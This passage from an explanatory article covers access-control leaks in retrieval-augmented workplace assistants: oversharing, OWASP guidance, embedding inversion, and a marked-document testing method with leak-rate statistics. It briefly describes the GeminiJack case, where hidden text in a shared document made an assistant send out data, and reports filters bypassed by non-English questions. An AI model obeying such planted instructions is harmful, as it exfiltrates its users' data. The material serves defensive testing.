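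The flaw had no patch when SecurityWeek reported it. A company that uses Chroma can look up the flaw's identifier, CVE-2026-45829, to find out whether its version is affected. The download figure is a poor measure of how many companies are at risk, because it includes repeated and automated downloads, and many of the resulting databases can't be reached from the internet.

Some operators leave their systems open to outsiders, who then need no software flaw to get in. In 2024, Trend Micro found vector stores exposed on the internet, along with 80 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Of the llama.cpp servers, 57 required no login, but this count cannot be used to estimate how many document indexes were open because these servers run models and are not vector databases.

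A larger exposure in October 2026 came from an open storage bucket, not from retrieval. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that Cybernews researchers found the bucket, which belonged to the AI service 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody confirmed that an attacker had taken them. Leaving a bucket of index backups open in the same way would expose every tenant's chunks at once.

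### When the source permissions were already too wide

A search system can copy every permission correctly and still show people documents they shouldn't see, a problem called oversharing. Suppose HR once opened a folder to all staff for an announcement and later saved salary reviews there. The folder's access control list admits everyone, so an engineer's search may return the reviews. The engineer could always have opened the folder in SharePoint, but would have had to know it existed. With the search assistant, anyone can find the reviews by asking about salaries.

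Neither leak rate detects this, because both are calculated by comparing the results with the ACL, which permits the access. The query violation rate would be zero. HR has to correct the folder's permissions, and the connector has to pick up the change; fixing the search software wouldn't help.

Some large companies paused Copilot, one of the first workplace assistants, because their permissions in SharePoint and similar tools were too complex or too loose, according to a report discussed on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2024). The person quoted in the report had a commercial interest in this explanation because he worked for Securiti, which sells software for the problem. The explanation is still believable, since a search tool makes years of careless sharing visible in a few days.

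Vendors' figures on oversharing can include legitimate access. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports a finding by the security vendor Concentric AI that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. An HR employee's assistant properly reading an HR memo is also access to a confidential record, so the figure measures how much sensitive material passes through the assistant, not how much of it reached the wrong person.

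To find oversharing, a company has to compare the ACLs with what the documents' owners intended. It can start by listing the documents that everyone may read, then use an account with no special rights to search them for salaries, health details and passwords. The owners then decide which results are mistakes. The company should do this before launch, because employees may otherwise find the overshared documents by accident.

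Planted instructions are a separate problem. In GeminiJack, a weakness in Google's workplace assistant, text hidden in a shared document could make the assistant send out data that its user was allowed to read. A permission test will not find this kind of weakness, because the permissions can be correct both at the source and in the index.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. One entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers unauthorised access to embeddings, leaks between groups that share a vector database, and embedding inversion. It also covers poisoned data and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour, such as less sympathetic answers, but these have little to do with permissions.

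For access control, it recommends vector stores that check permissions, strict partitions between groups of users, data labels, and detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. Such logs would have been useful in the Asana case, where customers had to request logs to find out whether their data had crossed into another account.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. The entry on vectors and embeddings fell from eighth to ninth place but kept the same scope, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Practitioners' votes account for three-quarters of the ranking. The rest is based on 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which OWASP could classify 6,639.

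The lower rank is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published software, such as the one in Chroma, and a company that copies its HR folder into an index without the ACL has no reason to file a report there. Some leaks through retrieval may also count as "sensitive information disclosure", which is second on the list. Incident counts can also mislead because they reflect defences as well as risk. By incidents alone, prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) would have dropped out of the top ten, which the list attributes to better defences rather than a smaller risk.

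An equally relevant entry in the 2026 edition covers hidden context, meaning everything in the prompt that the user can't see. It advises that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". By that standard, a chunk of the HR memo in the engineer's prompt is already a leak, even if the answer never mentions bonuses. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly tells companies in OWASP's September announcement to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access.

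Cyber Security News summarises the new edition's advice as "Authorize Before Retrieval", with access checks "prior to embedding generation". The slogan matches Namboothiri's principle, but the second phrase could mislead developers. If it refers to document embeddings, a single check at that point would not stop a reader whose access ends a month later, so the system has to check again at every search.

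The 2025 entry does not cover revoked permissions, deleted chunks, answer caches or response times, so a company that follows all of its advice may still need to test those.

### Clean results, clean answers and unreadable vectors

Liu and colleagues sorted the 118 studies in their survey by what each one mainly measured. Twenty-six measured whether a system kept restricted documents out of its searches or answers. Fourteen looked for protected wording or personal details in the text that users received, and seven tested whether an attacker could reconstruct source material without using the answers. Most of the others were about detecting the use of a document collection or resisting manipulation.

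None of these measurements can replace another. For each one, the table shows what could still happen to the HR memo after a perfect score.

| Perfect score | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| The engineer's searches return no chunk of the memo | A saved answer or note reveals the bonus, or a thief reconstructs text from the memo's embedding |
| The engineer's answers never mention the bonus | The memo is in the prompt, and a follow-up question brings out the amount |
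| An inversion attack recovers nothing from the stored embeddings | The search service returns the memo's text to the engineer |

Even tests of the answers can give different results. The eight-word filter in Liu and colleagues' experiment stopped the copying of long passages, so a tester who looked only for copied sentences would have recorded a complete success. But the attacker still recovered almost half of the hidden facts and matched the answer to the exact source document in 42.5% of cases.

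A test of whether stored embeddings are protected needs an attack that works on unprotected ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of *Ghost Vectors*, by Chakraborttii and colleagues, which tried to invert the embeddings of clinical notes. Even without protection, the reconstructions had a ROUGE-L of only 0.9 out of 100, because the ready-made attack model performed poorly on medical text. A score near zero after adding protection would not have shown whether the protection worked.

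The survey also helps explain why published success rates are so high. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but researchers almost always tested their own defences. Fifty-one studies allowed the attacker a single question and 25 allowed none, while only 11 let the attacker adapt later questions to earlier answers. Common test collections, such as Natural Questions, consist of general knowledge, little of which needs protecting. Companies therefore have good reason to have someone other than the builders run the tests, using documents similar to their own and asking follow-up questions.

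### A test with marked documents

The tester can start by writing documents that each contain an invented fact found nowhere else, such as a made-up project with an unusual budget. If that budget appears in an answer to an engineer, the model can't have learned it in training and is very unlikely to have produced it by chance. Because the facts are invented, a failed test also doesn't expose anyone's real salary.

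The example company needs a test account in each of its nine departments and ten marked documents, one for each department and one that everyone may read. The tester tries to retrieve every document from every account, which gives 90 combinations. Eighteen should succeed, because each account may read its own department's document and the company-wide one. The other 72 should fail.

The tester repeats these attempts through each route that can deliver text to a reader. The table uses HR's marked document and the engineering account as an example.

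| Route | What the tester does | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The engineer asks about the invented fact | A chunk of the document in the results or the prompt |
| Direct fetch | The engineer requests the document by its identifier | Its text, or a reply confirming that it exists |
| Cache | An HR account asks first, then the engineer asks the same question | Any part of HR's answer |
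| Summary | The system summarises a group of documents that includes this one, and the engineer asks about the group | The fact, or the document's name |
| Agent | The engineer gives an agent a task for which the fact would be useful | The fact in the prompt, in a saved note, in a message to another agent or in the answer |

With five routes, there are 450 attempts, of which 360 should fail. Direct fetch needs its own row because a service can check permissions on one route but not another, as MemClaw did. The cache test has to run in the order shown because an empty cache can't leak anything.

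If the company serves several tenants, the tester puts marked documents and accounts in each one. The tests should use the same type of credential each customer uses, not an administrator's key that may give access to everything.

Testing labels such as "confidential" requires separate marked items in every kind of folder that the connector reads. The correct result may be for the assistant to refuse even the document's owner. The Copilot bug affected two folders but not the inbox, so testing with one labelled email per mailbox would not have been enough.

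The wording of the questions matters if the system uses a model to judge what is confidential. Liu and colleagues describe a company filter whose recall fell to 74.35% when questions didn't name the project. Another filter blocked attempts in English to extract documents but let through 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% of those in Swahili. The tester should therefore include questions that describe the project without naming it, and questions in every language that employees use. A database filter that compares the engineer's groups with the ACL doesn't depend on the wording, so testing it requires fewer variations.

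The tester should check the answers, the prompt and the logs for each marked fact. An automatic search finds exact copies quickly. A person, or a second model whose judgements a person spot-checks, has to look for reworded facts, such as a budget of 4,310,000 euros described as "just over four million".

The permitted attempts matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a system that returns nothing to anyone passes all 360 forbidden attempts. If 40 of the 90 permitted attempts come back empty, the search is probably broken, and passing the forbidden attempts is little evidence that the permissions work. Defences that deliberately filter results can also make legitimate searches less useful. In one study in the survey, discarding chunks that were too similar or too dissimilar to the question reduced copying from the sources, but lowered the ROUGE-L score for ordinary answers from 39 to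 13.

Ten marked documents are too few to measure recall properly. To measure it, the tester can take ordinary questions from each department, find the ten best permitted chunks for each question with an exact scan, and count how many of them the real search returns. The sample should include questions about other departments' subjects and questions from people with very narrow access, because filtered searches lose the most results in those cases.

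### After access ends

Next, the tester removes some of the account's access and repeats the attempts. A failure to find the document is meaningful only if the account had found it by the same route before the change.

A reader can lose access in several ways, and a connector may handle one and miss another. The tester should remove a reader from the file's ACL, from its parent folder's ACL and from a group that can read the file. Azure's preview connector, for example, would pass a test that changed only the file's ACL but fail one that changed the folder's.

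This test measures how long the document remains retrievable. The tester repeats the attempts at intervals, perhaps after one minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day, and records when each route stops returning the document. The routes need separate figures because search may stop within minutes while the cache continues to return the old answer for a week. The company can then compare the longest time with the delay it has decided to accept.

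An agent session that was already running needs a separate attempt, because its prompt may still contain the document.

After deleting a marked document, the tester repeats all five routes with accounts that were allowed to read it, because a forbidden account would fail anyway. Someone with access to the storage then checks for leftover data. According to Liu and colleagues, *Ghost Vectors* found that an attacker can still invert embeddings that an HNSW index has only marked as deleted, until the operator rebuilds the index. A search would not have revealed these embeddings, because the index no longer returned them. On one collection, the text reconstructed from them had a ROUGE-L of 20.7 out of 100. Changing the encryption key regularly reduced this to zero.

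In the last part of the deletion test, the tester restores a backup from before the deletion into an isolated system and repeats the attempts. If the marked document comes back, the restore procedure has not applied the record of deletions.

The company should run the whole test before launch and after every change to the connector, the index, the permission software or the agent's tools. Asana's bug was apparently present in the first release of its server. A test between two tenants might have caught it, depending on conditions that Asana has not published, and would have taken far less time than contacting 1,000 customers.

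### How much zero leaks proves

Suppose the tester draws 300 questions at random from those that employees really ask, and none of them returns a forbidden chunk. If the true query violation rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 searches would be clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

In general, if n independent attempts produce no leaks, the highest rate p that is still consistent with the result satisfies

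(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3 / n.

| Independent attempts, all clean | Highest leak rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If employees make 10,000 searches a day, a 1% leak rate means that 100 of them return a forbidden chunk. The limit should be stricter for agents because they search many times per task. To show that at most 1% of 20-search tasks leak, the tester would need about 6,000 searches without a leak. The tester can automate these searches, since checking the retrieved chunks against the ACLs doesn't require a person or even a language model.

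The attempts have to be independent, but in practice they often aren't. Suppose the 300 questions cover 30 documents, with ten wordings for each. If a document's label decides the outcome regardless of the wording, the test has only 30 separate results, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. New documents and new readers add more information than new wordings do.

The 360 forbidden attempts with marked documents can't be used to calculate this kind of figure, because the tester chose them to cover every department and route. Many permission faults affect every case of one type and no others, like a connector that misses all changes to folders. If few people have recently lost access to a folder, a thousand random searches could easily miss that fault, while one well-chosen attempt would find it. A company needs chosen attempts to find faults and random searches to estimate how often ordinary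 searches leak.

Most published studies don't report how uncertain their results are. Liu and colleagues found that 72 of 118 studies reported single figures without a margin of error or a statistical test. When a vendor claims zero leaks, the buyer should ask how many attempts were made, how many different documents and readers they covered, and whether permitted searches still worked.

If one of the 300 random searches leaks, the 95% limit rises to about 1.6%. The cause matters more than that number, so the tester should trace the leaked chunk back to its label, its index and the code that returned it. The tester should then look for every other chunk with the same fault before running the test again with new questions.
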